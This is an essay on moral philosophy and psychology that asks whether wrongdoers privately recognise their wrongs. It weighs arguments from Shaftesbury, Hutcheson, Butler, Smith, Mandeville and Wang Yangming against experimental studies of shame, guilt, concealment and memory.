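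It also suggests where the persistence claim is most likely to be true. If people nearly everywhere easily learn to condemn cheating members of their own group, then someone who cheats her own employer has probably learned it too. The same isn't true of mistreating outsiders, or of customs that a whole society accepts, such as exposing infants. In those cases, Locke's wrongdoers may really have been as untroubled as they looked.

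## The argument that wrongdoers privately recognise the wrong

A wrongdoer who looks untroubled may still know perfectly well that what he is doing is wrong. The moral sense writers thought that most wrongdoers give themselves away sooner or later, and they pointed to things that anyone can observe, such as the horror of a man who has just killed his friend in a quarrel. None of them set this out as a single argument, but their remarks fit together as an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a mechanic uses when she concludes from a smell and a puddle that a fuel line is leaking. It goes roughly like this:

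1. Wrongdoers condemn other people for the kind of thing they do themselves.
2. They hide what they do.
3. They make excuses for it, to others and to themselves.
4. They suffer afterwards, even when nobody suspects them.
5. The best explanation of all four is that they recognise the wrong in what they do.
6. So, probably, they recognise it.

Many wrongdoers do all four of these things, quite possibly including the bookkeeper with the false invoices. Whether the conclusion follows depends a lot on what "recognise the wrong" means, because a person might recognise any of the following:

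- that there are some moral distinctions, so that at least some conduct deserves praise or blame;
- that a certain kind of act, such as stealing from an employer, is wrong;
- that the thing she herself is doing now is wrong.

The claim that an innate moral sense survives wrongdoing requires wrongdoers to recognise that what they are doing is wrong. A bookkeeper must be able to draw some moral distinctions to judge that her own invoice is morally wrong, but she can draw such distinctions without applying them to her invoices.

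### What the ruffian knows

The best-known example is Shaftesbury's ruffian, who dies under torture rather than name his associates. Shaftesbury wrote that he acts "out of a sense of Fidelity and Honour of any kind", and so "has certainly some Principle of Virtue, however he may misapply it" (reprinted in Selby-Bigge's *British Moralists*). Shaftesbury added the case of a condemned criminal who chose to die with his companions rather than execute them.

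The executioner story is better evidence than the ruffian story, because it is harder to find a selfish reason for dying with one's friends. Shaftesbury stipulates that the ruffian acts from honour, but a real ruffian might keep silent out of pride, or to protect his family from the gang. Both stories show only that wrongdoers draw some moral distinctions. Neither man gives any sign of condemning robbery, let alone while he is robbing someone. Shaftesbury was defending only the saying that it is "as hard to find a Man wholly Ill, as wholly Good", and a man can be partly good without objecting to theft.

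David Hume made a similar claim in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He wrote that people who deny the reality of moral distinctions "may be ranked among the disingenuous disputants", since nobody could seriously believe that all characters and actions deserve the same regard. He advised against arguing with such people, because he thought that if left alone they would probably come round to common sense out of weariness. Hume may well be right that hardly anyone is indifferent to the difference between a kind nurse and a torturer. But he was talking about people who reject every moral distinction, and a thief who disapproves of anything at all is not one of them. At the end of the same book, Hume described a "sensible knave" who considers honesty a good general rule but cheats whenever it is safe. Hume didn't insist that this man must secretly feel reluctant to do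 wrong, and he admitted that if the man doesn't, it would be hard to find an argument that would satisfy him.

Shaftesbury came closer to the persistence claim when he discussed how people react to one another's characters. However corrupt the heart is, he wrote, it "in all disinterested Cases, must approve in some measure" of what is honest, and disapprove of what is dishonest. If so, a swindler watching a play about a swindler will side with the victim, which suggests he recognises swindling as wrong. But the claim doesn't cover the case that matters most here, the swindler's judgment of his own fraud, because he has an interest in it while he is profiting from it.

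### Condemning, hiding and excusing

A thief who shouts at the man who stole his coat may be angry only about losing it. To rule out self-interest as the explanation, Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue*, looked for people who approve of what goes against their own interests. "We can approve the Justice of a Sentence against our selves", he wrote. A condemned traitor may approve of Cicero's vigilance in uncovering conspiracies, although the traitor would be much better off if nobody so shrewd had ever lived. A traitor who cared only about himself would have no reason to approve.

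This reaction would be impressive, since the conspiracy was the traitor's own. But Hutcheson said only that a traitor *may* react this way, and didn't name one who had. He could have cited the penitent speeches that condemned criminals made from the scaffold, but chaplains pressed them to repent in public and the crowd expected it, so the speeches may not have been sincere.

Public condemnation of other people is weaker evidence that wrongdoers privately recognise the wrong. A bookkeeper who commits fraud and calls for longer sentences for it may only know what honest people say about fraud and want to sound like them. Selby-Bigge thought the British moralists were asking what right and wrong are, given that even the "evil-liver pays the tribute of hypocrisy" to them. This hypocrisy shows that the evil-liver knows the local standard and sees some advantage in appearing to meet it, but both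 are possible without accepting the standard.

Hutcheson himself gave the best reason not to treat concealment as evidence of shame. A merchant who has lost a ship, or sent his goods to a very bad market, will hide the fact to protect his credit, but he feels none of the "Anguish, that Dejection of Mind, and Self-condemnation" of a man whose treachery has come to light. People even boast of losses they have suffered in a good cause, although this reveals that they have less money. Hutcheson rightly used this comparison to argue that shame can't be merely a fear of losing business. But it also means that someone who sees only that a man hides his accounts can't tell whether he is ashamed. Distinguishing shame from fear of losing business would take something like the studies of guilt and shame.

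Excuses are more informative. When the bookkeeper tells herself that she is only borrowing the money, she concedes that taking it outright would need some defence, which is decent evidence that she recognises stealing from an employer as wrong. But her excuse supports the persistence claim only if she doesn't quite believe it, because otherwise she doesn't think she is stealing and the claim is false of her.

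Hutcheson thought that people come to believe their excuses. He wrote that we nearly always struggle to harm a person we admire and are troubled afterwards, unless we have first "blinded our selves into a bad Opinion" of him. He also suspected that nobody had ever "pursu'd Vice long with Peace of Mind" without imagining some moral good in it, as his robbers do when they think of themselves as gallant and their victims as mean. This is a large concession, because if Hutcheson was right, remorse is common among people who have recently started doing wrong, but most of those who have done it contentedly for years no longer see it as wrong.

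### The criminal whom nobody suspects

Much therefore depends on the fourth premise. Adam Smith gave the fullest description of remorse in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Once his criminal has satisfied the passion that drove him, he begins to think coolly about what he did. He can no longer enter into his own motives, which now seem as detestable to him as they always did to everyone else. He flees other people because he can't bear to face them, but finds solitude even worse and comes back. Smith called remorse "of all the sentiments which can enter the human breast the most dreadful", and thought it consisted of shame at the conduct, grief for its effects, pity for those who suffer by it, and dread of a punishment that the criminal knows he has provoked.

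Dread of punishment could explain a good deal of this, so Smith also considered a man who is certain that nobody will ever find out. Smith thought this man would still look back on his conduct as an impartial spectator would see it, and feel much of the shame he would feel if everyone knew. His best evidence was that some murderers, who had planned so coolly that nobody suspected them, later confessed of their own accord. He thought they hoped to make their peace with other people by accepting death. Fear of being caught doesn't explain these confessions well, because confessing brings on what the murderer fears. Fear of God might explain them, and so might the strain of waiting to be caught. Still, they are harder to explain than anything else on the list without supposing that the criminal judges his own act to be wrong.

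Butler proposed a simpler test in his first sermon. Suppose a man relieves an innocent person in great distress and later, in a fury, does terrible harm to a friend who has given him no just cause. Afterwards he thinks calmly about both actions, ignoring their consequences for himself. Butler thought the claim that any common man would feel the same about the two was too obviously false to need refuting. His conclusion is hard to deny, at least if "common" allows a few exceptions.

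Suffering after a crime isn't always remorse. Selby-Bigge, summarising Butler, offers a way to tell the difference: self-love treats the pain that follows an action as a natural consequence, while conscience treats it as a punishment. If an imprisoned bookkeeper is miserable only because she was caught, her misery is no evidence that she recognises any wrong, but she does recognise it if she thinks she deserves to suffer. Hutcheson's traitor, who approves of his own sentence, would pass this test, and so would Smith's murderers if Smith was right about why they confessed.

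All these people recognise the wrong after they have done it. The persistence claim also covers the time of the act, and Hutcheson and Smith were much less confident about that. Hutcheson wrote that when vices come from love of pleasure or violent passion, the agent is generally "soon sensible of their Evil", and sometimes "amidst the heat of the Action". Many people, then, may see nothing wrong until later. He had already conceded that violent passions, "while they last, will make them approve very bad Actions". Smith also thought that the eagerness of passion seldom lets people view what they are about to do as an impartial person would.

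Shaftesbury's example of a man who kills his companion in a passion also leaves it unclear whether wrongdoers recognise the wrong as they act. The man's revenge turns to pity as soon as he sees what he has done. Perhaps he knew all along that it was wrong, but his anger suppressed that knowledge. Aristotle thought something like this happens in weakness of will, where a person overcome by passion has the relevant knowledge only in the way a drunk man has it when he recites verses about it. Or perhaps the man didn't recognise the wrong until he saw the body. His remorse would be the same either way, so we can't use it to tell which is true.

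The bookkeeper's crime suits the argument better than a blow struck in anger because she repeats it every month. If she feels remorse on the first of February for what she did in January, she has already judged her own conduct wrong by the time she types the next such invoice. To avoid recognising the wrong again, she would have to forget that judgement or find an excuse she believes. When wrongdoing is calm and repeated, remorse is therefore better evidence that the wrongdoer recognised the wrong at the time of the act, provided the remorse comes early and she has no excuse ready for the following month.

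### Butler on why people do it anyway

Locke had doubted that people could clearly recognise a moral rule and calmly break it. Butler's distinction between the authority of conscience and its strength makes this much less puzzling. A clerk can know that his manager has the right to give an order and still ignore it. Selby-Bigge reports that critics of the moral sense asked whether, if moral recognition is just a feeling that attracts people to good conduct, a man with a weak feeling, or none, has an excuse for his crimes. For Butler he has no excuse, because the authority of conscience doesn't depend on how strongly he feels it.

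But this shows only that wrongdoers could recognise the wrong and still act as they do, not that they actually recognise it. For the stronger claim, Butler relied on his view that conscience works automatically. In his second sermon, he wrote that it judges a man and his actions "without being consulted, without being advised with", and goes on to anticipate a higher judgement by God unless it is forcibly stopped. If conscience works like this, a wrongdoer can't avoid its judgement merely by not consulting it. Butler presented this as a plain fact about human nature that readers could confirm by looking into themselves, but people who read sermons may not be representative of people in general.

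Butler placed conscience above the appetites partly because it is a principle of reflection. Selby-Bigge points out that cool self-love is also a principle of reflection, and that Butler seems in places to give it equal authority. A bookkeeper who weighs the risks and then steals to pay off her mortgage early is following a principle to which Butler gave authority, unlike his man who rushes into ruin for a moment's pleasure. Butler believed that conscience and self-love never really conflict, because God will ensure that virtue is rewarded in the end. A thief who doesn't believe this could accept that her conscience has authority and still think that her interests have just as much.

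### Wang Yangming's thief

Two centuries before Butler, the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) made a bolder claim in a poem quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming*: "Everyone has within an unerring compass". Hutcheson never claimed nearly as much for the moral sense. Wang became convinced that people should look for moral truth in their own minds after a powerful eunuch had him publicly beaten and exiled to a remote post in Guizhou.

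Wang called this capacity *liangzhi*, which translators often render as "innate knowledge". The word comes from the *Mencius*, where it refers to people's untaught recognition that they should love their parents and respect their older brothers. In the *Instructions for Practical Living*, a collection of Wang's conversations and letters, he says that nothing a person does can destroy it. According to Wang, even a thief knows that he ought not to be a thief, and is embarrassed if you call him one. A student replied that selfish desires only cover innate knowledge, as clouds cover a sun that is still there, and Wang praised him.

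The thief's embarrassment proves little by itself, because people also blush at insults they think they don't deserve. *The Introspective Model of Genuine Knowledge in Wang Yangming* (Lederman 2022) examines the doctrine behind the example and argues that *liangzhi* is primarily a capacity to know one's own mind. Whenever an inclination arises, such as an urge to pocket some money, the person knows through *liangzhi* whether it is good or bad. This knowledge is automatic and effortless, and it doesn't depend on how virtuous the person is. On this reading, Wang holds that every wrongdoer recognises the wrong in their own action every time, as they do it, which is a much stronger claim than Shaftesbury or Hutcheson made.

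Wang's evidence was that a "petty person" who will stop at nothing still ashamedly hides his faults and makes a show of being good when he meets someone virtuous. Wang inferred that the petty person's *liangzhi* is still partly unobscured. This is slightly better evidence than ordinary concealment, since the virtuous person may pose no danger to him. But he would behave the same way if he only wanted a good person's respect.

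Wang was also famous for the doctrine of the unity of knowledge and action, which seems to rule out a thief who knows that stealing is wrong. He avoided the contradiction by applying the doctrine only to an elevated form of knowledge, which he sometimes called "genuine knowledge". A later philosopher, Wang Fuzhi, complained that what Wang called knowledge was not knowledge. Lederman thinks the distinction has real content. The thief's *liangzhi* knows that his inclination is bad. But he goes along with it when he should wholeheartedly hate it, and because of this he also takes it to be good. His mind is therefore in conflict, while someone with genuine knowledge does not have this conflict.

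Lederman compares this to a native Chinese speaker who always pronounces the sound "zh" correctly, with his tongue at the back of his palate. When he thinks about how he does it, he comes to believe that he puts his tongue against his lower teeth. This belief is false, but there is a good case that he also knows how he makes the sound, because he makes it correctly and on purpose.

Wang's example of the thief doesn't fit easily with his claim, made in one conversation, that bad emotions disappear as soon as a person's *liangzhi* becomes aware of them. Lederman notes that if this were true of the thief, there would be no thieves. He resolves the problem by reading the claim as being about genuine knowledge, which the thief doesn't have.

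Lederman's reading may be the best defence of the persistence claim, because it describes how a bookkeeper could sincerely say that her theft is fair and still know that it isn't. It also suggests what evidence to look for. The speaker shows what he knows by pronouncing the sound correctly. The bookkeeper would have to behave in ways that depend on whether an act is wrong, not only on whether other people are likely to object. One test is whether she feels uneasy about breaking a promise to someone who has since died, when nobody else knows that she made it. Wang offers nothing like this. He is confident that every wrongdoer has this knowledge because his theory of the mind implies it, and he uses an embarrassed thief only as an illustration.

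### Is recognition the best explanation?

Wrongdoers know which acts other people condemn and punish, and they don't want to be condemned or punished, so most of the evidence is what we would expect whether or not they also privately recognise the wrong. Someone with that knowledge and that motive would join in when others condemn fraud, hide her own, have an excuse ready and sleep badly. Shaftesbury himself thought that even the wickedest creature alive knows that injuring people provokes them. A defender of the argument could admit that each observation has some other explanation, and reply that recognition explains all four at once, while a sceptic has to blame condemnation on self-interest, concealment on fear, excuses on vanity and suffering on superstition. That reply is weak because the sceptic can explain most of the evidence by the wish to avoid condemnation and punishment.

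Some wrongdoers suffer even though they feel sure that nobody will ever find out. A sceptic might say that they are imagining what others would think of them. Smith would have partly agreed, but the spectator in his theory is impartial and well informed, so someone who shrinks from that spectator's view is already condemning himself. The sceptic's explanation differs from Smith's only if the wrongdoer is imagining his actual neighbours, including their prejudices. This probably happens quite often, but it doesn't explain very well why a murderer would give himself up because he thinks he deserves to die.

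The pieces of evidence differ greatly in strength, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an embezzler recognises her theft as wrong. If 98% of embezzlers hide their thefts whether or not they recognise the wrong, learning that she hid hers leaves that chance at 50%. Now suppose that 40% of those who recognise the wrong suffer remorse when they feel completely safe, while 5% of the others suffer something that looks just like it. Learning that she suffers in this way raises the chance that she recognises the wrong to about 89%, while learning that she doesn't lowers it only to about 39%. Remorse in someone who feels safe is therefore good evidence of recognition, but its absence is fairly weak evidence against it.

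The argument also doesn't apply to people who show none of the signs. The Greeks and Romans who exposed infants, as Locke described them, didn't hide it, condemn their neighbours for it or suffer afterwards, so the premises are false of them and they may have recognised nothing. The argument is strongest for someone like the bookkeeper, who secretly breaks a rule that her own community accepts and has weeks between invoices to think about it. Many people in her position probably do recognise that they are doing wrong, at least in the early months. Hutcheson and Butler mostly kept to words like "generally" and "any common man", which is about as much as their evidence supports. Wang's claim about "everyone" would need much stronger evidence than blushing.

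## What guilt, shame and concealment can show

Wang Yangming's thief is embarrassed when someone calls him a thief. He may feel guilty about stealing, but people redden, look away or lie awake for several reasons, and only some of these involve recognising a wrong. We need to know what kind of distress a wrongdoer feels before we can use it as evidence that he sees the wrong.

### Four ways to feel bad about a theft

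Suppose the bookkeeper with the false invoices can't sleep on the last night of the month. She could be feeling any of the following:

- She is afraid of punishment. The auditor might look up the supplier's address, and then she would lose her job or go to prison. This shows only that she knows what other people punish.
- She regrets the theft, meaning that she wishes she had acted differently, perhaps because she spent the money on a car that broke down. People also regret losing bets and bad haircuts, so regret doesn't show that she sees anything wrong in what she did.
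- She is ashamed. She feels that she is a lesser person, or that other people would see her as one. This shows that she falls short of some standard and knows it, but the standard may belong to other people and needn't be a moral one.
- She feels guilty, meaning distressed at having done something wrong. If this really is what she feels, then she recognises the wrong, because thinking that one has done wrong is part of feeling guilty.

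She may well feel all four at once. One way to separate them is to imagine what would make each go away. If a flood destroyed the ledgers, she would no longer have reason to fear the auditor, and she would have less reason to worry about what people might think of her. Her guilt should remain, because she still took the money. If she discovered instead that the firm had owed her the money, most of her guilt should go, though she might still feel bad about having meant to steal. Her fear could easily remain, since the auditor might not believe her.

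Even guilt doesn't quite guarantee that a person recognizes he has done wrong. A man who grew up in a sect that forbids dancing may feel something like guilt when he dances at his own wedding, years after he stopped believing dancing is wrong. Perhaps this isn't really guilt, or perhaps guilt can outlast the belief that produced it. Either way, his feeling is better evidence of what his parents taught him than of what he now thinks.

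June Tangney and several other psychologists reject the common view that shame is a public emotion and guilt a private one. *The true trigger of shame* (Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues, 2018) summarises their view, on which the difference lies in what people blame. A student who fails an exam feels shame if she blames her own stupidity, and guilt if she blames not having studied. As evidence, they cite people's own accounts of times they felt ashamed or guilty, in which having other people around did not make shame any more likely relative to guilt. On this view, a wrongdoer can feel shame when she is alone, and when she does, she is judging herself by her own standards. Shame would then be nearly as good a sign of recognition as guilt, at least when it is about something she did to another person. Robertson and colleagues think this view is mistaken, and the disagreement long predates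 their paper.

### Hutcheson's argument from shame

Hutcheson thought that nobody could feel shame without a moral sense. In the fifth section of his inquiry into virtue, he observed that other people's bad opinion makes us miserable even when we expect them to do us no other harm. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A man who is safe from punishment can still be uneasy at the whole world's knowing what he did.
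2. If people thought of actions only as profitable or harmful to themselves, he would have no reason to be uneasy, unless he expected some loss, such as losing customers.
3. But people aren't ashamed of everything that might lose them customers, as the merchant with the shipwreck shows, and they are sometimes proud of it.
4. So an ashamed person is responding to a kind of badness that isn't disadvantage, and he needs a moral sense to have any idea of it.

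Hutcheson supported the last step with an analysis of honour, which he took to be the opposite of shame. Fame isn't enough for honour, he argued, because everyone may know about a miser without honouring him. Usefulness isn't enough either. An enemy we bribe to betray his own side may be extremely useful to us, but we don't honour him, while we do honour people who sincerely try to serve the public and fail. To honour someone is therefore to think that he has acted morally well, not just profitably. Rewards can't create this idea in people who lack it, just as, in Hutcheson's example, a government that offered statues and titles to musicians would get many people to take up music but wouldn't give any of them a good ear.

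This is a good argument that somebody must have standards other than profit, since otherwise there would be nothing to be ashamed of, but a much weaker argument that the ashamed person shares those standards. Hutcheson claimed that he does, but a few pages later he described a man who is uneasy because others wrongly think his action vicious, and another who enjoys being honoured for something in which he sees no moral good. Hutcheson also treated the dislike of other people's bad opinion as a part of human nature separate from the moral sense. A bookkeeper who had this dislike but no moral sense could learn what her colleagues despise and dread their finding out that she had done it.

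Hutcheson briefly made a better argument in the same section, directed at a particular opponent. He reasoned that if people cared about acting well only for honour, they would never be dissatisfied with themselves for what they do alone, yet they are.

### Mandeville's answer

Mandeville thought that pride could explain moral behaviour without a moral sense. In his account, in the essay on the origin of moral virtue in *The Fable of the Bees or Private Vices, Publick Benefits* (Online Library of Liberty), the people who first civilised mankind wanted others to give up their own pleasures for the public good. They couldn't reward everyone for doing so, so they offered praise instead. They told people that humanity had two classes, a low one that chases every appetite and a noble one that masters its passions for the sake of others. Nobody wanted to belong to the low class. Those who kept indulging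 themselves were ashamed to admit it, so they hid their failings and praised self-denial as loudly as anyone. He concluded that the moral virtues are "the Political Offspring which Flattery begot upon Pride".

He said only that this was, or at least might have been, how it happened. His evidence came from everyday family life. A nurse extravagantly praises a toddler's clumsy curtsy, and the toddler soon learns to make good ones. Her older sister, who can curtsy much better, is close to tears at the injustice until someone whispers that the praise is only to please the baby. A mother gets her small son to pull off his hat by telling him that he is a man, and if he does it again when she asks, she calls him a captain or a lord mayor.

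Hutcheson replied that children don't care about curtsies when they are alone, except to practise for company, whereas adults reproach themselves for things they have done alone. This is a difference between manners and morals. If all of morality worked like curtsying, people would have no reason to feel bad about a betrayal that nobody will discover.

But Mandeville's account already allowed for shame felt in private. He defined shame as a sorrowful reflection on our own unworthiness, which comes from fearing that others "either do, or might, if they knew all, deservedly despise us". The words "might, if they knew all" mean that nobody else has to be present. In his example, a respectable young woman overhears people talking lewdly in the next room, and nobody knows she can hear. She will listen without blushing, or at least without shame. But if they happen to mention something of which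 she is secretly guilty, it is ten to one that she will blush, although nobody can see her, because she fears the contempt she would meet if everyone knew. So Hutcheson's solitary wrongdoer can't settle the dispute.

The word "deservedly" in Mandeville's definition is awkward for him, though. If the young woman thinks that people would *deservedly* despise her, then she apparently thinks she has done something contemptible, which is close to what Hutcheson wanted to prove. Mandeville could reply that she only expects them to apply the usual standards correctly, or he could drop the word. In the same remark, he pointed out that soldiers forced into battle still enjoy the honour they get for it, though they know they don't deserve it. If so, people can presumably also suffer from contempt they know they don't deserve. Psychologists can test whether they do.

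Mandeville himself also sometimes inferred guilt from behaviour. Elsewhere in the *Fable*, he noticed that some people refuse to eat chickens they have raised, although they happily eat birds from the market, and he saw in this "something like a consciousness of guilt". Fear of contempt can't explain the refusal, because hardly anyone in his day would have despised them for eating their own hens. They may only have been fond of the birds. Still, the example is surprising from a writer who traced virtue to flattery, and it shows that we should look for recognition in cases where people give something up even though nobody else would have objected.

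### Shame at things that aren't wrong

Hutcheson conceded that people are ashamed of innocent things. They don't like to be seen relieving themselves, though they know it involves no vice. Married couples hide their sexual pleasures. People eating an expensive delicacy alone would rather not be caught, but are proud to serve the same dish to guests. Many would blush if a visitor surprised them over a dinner of cold meat, but the survivors of the siege of Derry boasted of having eaten dogs and horses.

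Hutcheson tried to explain most of these examples by saying that people confusedly associate them with some moral fault. Private pleasures look selfish, and poor food or clothing may suggest that a person is mean, idle or incompetent. The siege fits this explanation well, because the dinner was even worse than cold meat but gave no reason to think badly of the character of the people eating it. It fits Mandeville's view equally well, because people admire the survivors of a siege. For some of the examples, Hutcheson didn't really offer a moral explanation, and said instead that people are ashamed of whatever their country considers indecent, even when they know it is only a custom. In those cases, shame isn't evidence that the ashamed person thinks he has done wrong.

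Robertson and colleagues tested whether people feel ashamed when they know they are innocent. They recruited 277 American adults online and asked them to imagine being a waiter at a bar where five waiters pool their tips. The waiter needs change, so he puts his own $50 bill into the tip box and takes out $50 in smaller notes. In one version, he is alone. In another, two colleagues come in looking for a lost phone while his hand is in the box, and he can't tell whether they noticed. In a third, the colleagues stare straight at him. Participants rated how much shame they would feel on a scale from 1 to 5.

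People expected to feel more shame when the colleagues were more likely to take the waiter for a thief. The published statistics for this comparison cover about 160 people. The version they read accounted for roughly 10% of the variation in shame and 22% of the variation in related reactions, such as wanting to leave or to avoid eye contact. The difference in shame between the distracted colleagues and the staring ones was small enough to be due to chance. These are predictions about an imaginary situation, and some participants may have used "shame" to mean embarrassment. But embarrassment is also a likely explanation of the thief's blush, so that possibility does little to support using the blush as evidence.

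In the second experiment, Robertson and colleagues manipulated what people actually experienced. They had 57 female students get to know one another in small groups, then gave each student tokens worth two cents apiece. She could keep them or put them in a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally. The group earned the most if everyone gave everything, but each student earned the most by giving nothing. On average, students gave 67% of their tokens. The experimenters then told each student that all the others had given everything. They also told about half the students, picked at random, that nobody wanted to go on working with them, and showed them comments such as "I don't like being with people who won't help". They told the rest that everybody wanted to continue with them.

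The rejected students felt more ashamed (a correlation of 0.37), while how much they had given made practically no difference (0.03 or less). Among the 25 students who had given every token they had, the correlation between rejection and shame was nearly the same (0.33), although a group this small could produce that by chance.

The researchers conclude that being devalued by others is enough to cause shame, and that wrongdoing is unnecessary. The two experiments support this fairly well. They also suggest that shame is about other people's opinion and not one's own, but the evidence for this stronger claim is thin. The game allowed students to keep their tokens, so a student who kept most of them had hardly done anything wrong, and it isn't very surprising that she wasn't ashamed. Robertson and colleagues were a little surprised, and suggest that the less generous students may have thought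 they had given about as much as everyone else. That is hard to believe, because the experimenters had just told them that everyone else gave everything. The published results are also about shame, not guilt, so they don't show whether the students who kept their tokens felt guilty.

The paper opens with a case that is more ambiguous than Robertson and colleagues suggest. Joseph Dick, an American sailor, confessed in the late 1990s to a rape and murder that he could not have committed, because he was on duty aboard his ship. The DNA matched another man. After long and aggressive interrogation, Dick came to feel responsible, and he later publicly apologised to the victim's family. He felt ashamed without having done anything wrong, but he seems to have believed that he had done something terrible. If anything, his shame suggests that he recognised murder as wrong. Better examples of shame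 without wrongdoing are the prisoners who maintain their innocence throughout and say they feel ashamed anyway, because a court has publicly declared them guilty.

Other studies by some of the same researchers compare how ashamed people would be of something with how badly others would think of them for it. In a 2016 study, according to Inverse, about 900 people in the United States, India and Israel considered two dozen scenarios, including ones about stinginess, infidelity and physical weakness. Some said how negatively they would view the person described, while others said how ashamed they would be if they were that person. The two sets of answers matched very closely. A later study found the same in 15 small-scale societies, where people's shame even matched the disapproval of people in foreign societies, as Bownds (2018) reports in *Constancy of the architecture of shame across cultures*.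 Daniel Sznycer, who led this work, says in UC Santa Barbara's *The Universality of Shame* that shame's function is to stop us from damaging our relationships, much as pain stops us from damaging our bodies.

The close match is weaker evidence for this theory than it looks. If people share a moral sense, as Hutcheson thought, they will be most ashamed of whatever they condemn most in others, without having to work out what anyone else thinks. He would also have expected the match with foreigners. Physical weakness fits his view less well, since people are ashamed of it and look down on it although it isn't a wrong. The experiment with the tip box is more useful because it separates what the person did from what others believe he did.

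So an ashamed bookkeeper probably thinks other people would condemn her. She may agree with them, but her shame isn't good evidence that she does.

### Not wanting to talk about it

Most people don't like discussing their vices. A drinker changes the subject, and a man who is unkind to his mother gives short answers when someone asks after her. The natural explanation seems to be that they know they are in the wrong and don't want to face it, but they might just not want the listener to think less of them.

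These explanations predict different things when the listener can't harm the speaker. Suppose the bookkeeper talks to a stranger on a train, and neither knows the other's name. If she fears only losing people's esteem, she should describe the invoices freely, and perhaps enjoy how clever they are. If she sees the theft as wrong, she should still be somewhat reluctant, because saying it aloud means admitting it to herself. The same goes for a listener who has falsified accounts and thinks nothing of it. If she cares only about esteem, she would have no reason to hold back with such a listener, and might even exaggerate.

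It would also help to know what else she finds hard to discuss. Mandeville described people of low rank who wore fine clothes on holidays and carefully hid their trades and where they lived. Their trades weren't wicked, but they would have lost some respect if others had known the truth. If the bookkeeper is as evasive about having grown up poor as she is about the invoices, she is probably worried about losing respect in both cases. If she talks easily about her childhood, even though her colleagues are snobs, and goes silent only about the money, she is more likely to think that taking it was wrong.

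Fear of what the listener will think explains part of this reluctance. In their 2007 review *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan found that people admit to more illegal drug use on a form they fill in themselves than to an interviewer. The drug use is equally wrong in both cases, so its wrongness can't explain the difference. But fear for one's reputation may not explain all of the reluctance, because some people may also lie on the form, and these results don't show why.

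Recognising a wrong can also make people want to talk about it. The murderers Adam Smith describes confessed when nobody suspected them, and people tell priests, therapists and strangers things that they hide from their families. If guilt makes people want to confess and fear for their reputation keeps them quiet, then someone who never mentions her thefts to anyone might be less likely to feel guilty than someone who occasionally starts to and stops. A thief's reluctance to talk to her employer is therefore almost no evidence that she feels guilty, and an unfinished confession to someone who had no way of finding out is stronger evidence.

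The speaker may also avoid the subject when alone. Barwis thought that guilty people suffer most when they are alone at night, because darkness and silence remove their usual distractions and conscience can then attack "with superior advantage". Someone who feared only other people's opinion might expect to feel better alone. But ordinary worries, including the fear of being caught, also get worse at night. It would be stronger evidence of conscience if the bookkeeper avoided thinking about the theft even after every risk of discovery had passed.

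### How much a hidden theft is worth as evidence

Concealment by itself proves little, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the bookkeeper either recognises her theft as wrong or merely fears other people, and that the two are equally likely to begin with. Suppose also that 90% of thieves who recognise the wrong hide the theft, and that 80% of those who merely fear others do. Learning that she hid it raises the probability that she recognises the wrong only from 0.50 to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53.

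Now suppose we learn that she anonymously returned the money to the firm. Say that 20% of thieves who recognise the wrong do this at some point, and only 2% of the others. The probability that she recognises the wrong is then 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.02), or about 0.91. If she hadn't repaid it, the probability would have fallen only from 0.5 to about 0.45, because most thieves of either kind never repay anything.

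The 2% figure matters most here. Anonymous repayment is good evidence because fear of other people gives a thief so little reason to repay. She gets no thanks, and the envelope might lead someone to her. If a tenth of the merely fearful also repaid, perhaps because they superstitiously blamed the theft for a run of bad luck, repayment would raise the probability only to about 0.67. People do make such repayments. Since 1811, the US Treasury has had a "Conscience Fund" for money that people send in, often anonymously, because they once cheated or stole from the government. Letters to such a fund are evidence only about the people who write them, not about the much larger number who cheated the government and kept the money.

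The calculation also shows that openness can be more informative than hiding. On the same invented figures, 10% of those who recognise the wrong make no effort to hide it, compared with 20% of those who don't. If the bookkeeper leaves the false invoices lying on her desk, the probability that she recognises the wrong falls to about 0.33. Locke likewise thought it significant that the Greeks and Romans who exposed their infants did so openly.

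### Do people forget what they did?

A wrongdoer who shows no guilt years later may have felt plenty at the time and since forgotten it. Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino argued in 2016 that this is common. In nine studies with 2,109 participants, they reported that people's memories of their own unethical acts become less clear and vivid over time than their memories of other acts. They called this effect "unethical amnesia" and suggested that it happens because the memories are uncomfortable.

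If this were true, it would help the persistence claim in one way and make it harder to test in another. People would hardly blur a memory because it was uncomfortable unless something about the act bothered them. But someone who asked them about it a year later would find little guilt, and couldn't tell whether it had faded or had never been there. (A fading of the emotional reaction to one's own repeated dishonesty would be a different process.)

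However, the finding hasn't replicated well. Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018) pointed out that a memory can feel vague and still be accurate, and that only one of the original studies had measured accuracy. They repeated that study with 228 people who imagined committing an ethical violation, then again with 232 people and extra measures, and then ran a variation with another 228. They found no evidence of unethical amnesia. FORRT's *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one other attempt, from 2024, which also failed.

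These failures don't rule out that people forget real misdeeds, since imagining a misdeed is probably much less uncomfortable than committing one. But there is little reason to expect that they do. Stanley and colleagues note that people generally remember emotional experiences better than neutral ones, so the bookkeeper should remember a theft that upset her. Telling the owner every January that the accounts are in order probably wouldn't make her forget it either. *Can false denials turn fact into fiction* reports an experiment in which people repeatedly denied something they had done and did not forget it.

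### People who have killed or badly hurt someone

Ceri Evans and colleagues (2007) interviewed 105 young offenders who had killed or seriously injured someone. They found that 46% had distressing memories of the attack that came back against their will, and 6% had post-traumatic stress disorder. These memories were more common in offenders whose beliefs before the attack had been less antisocial, which is roughly what we would expect if the memories came partly from breaking a rule the offender accepted.

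Over half of the offenders reported no intrusive memories. They may still have seen the attack as wrong, because people can judge an act to be wrong without having flashbacks of it. Some of the offenders who did have intrusive memories may have been reliving the danger rather than the wrong. An attack is frightening and chaotic for the attacker too, and these offenders had felt more fear and helplessness during it than the others had.

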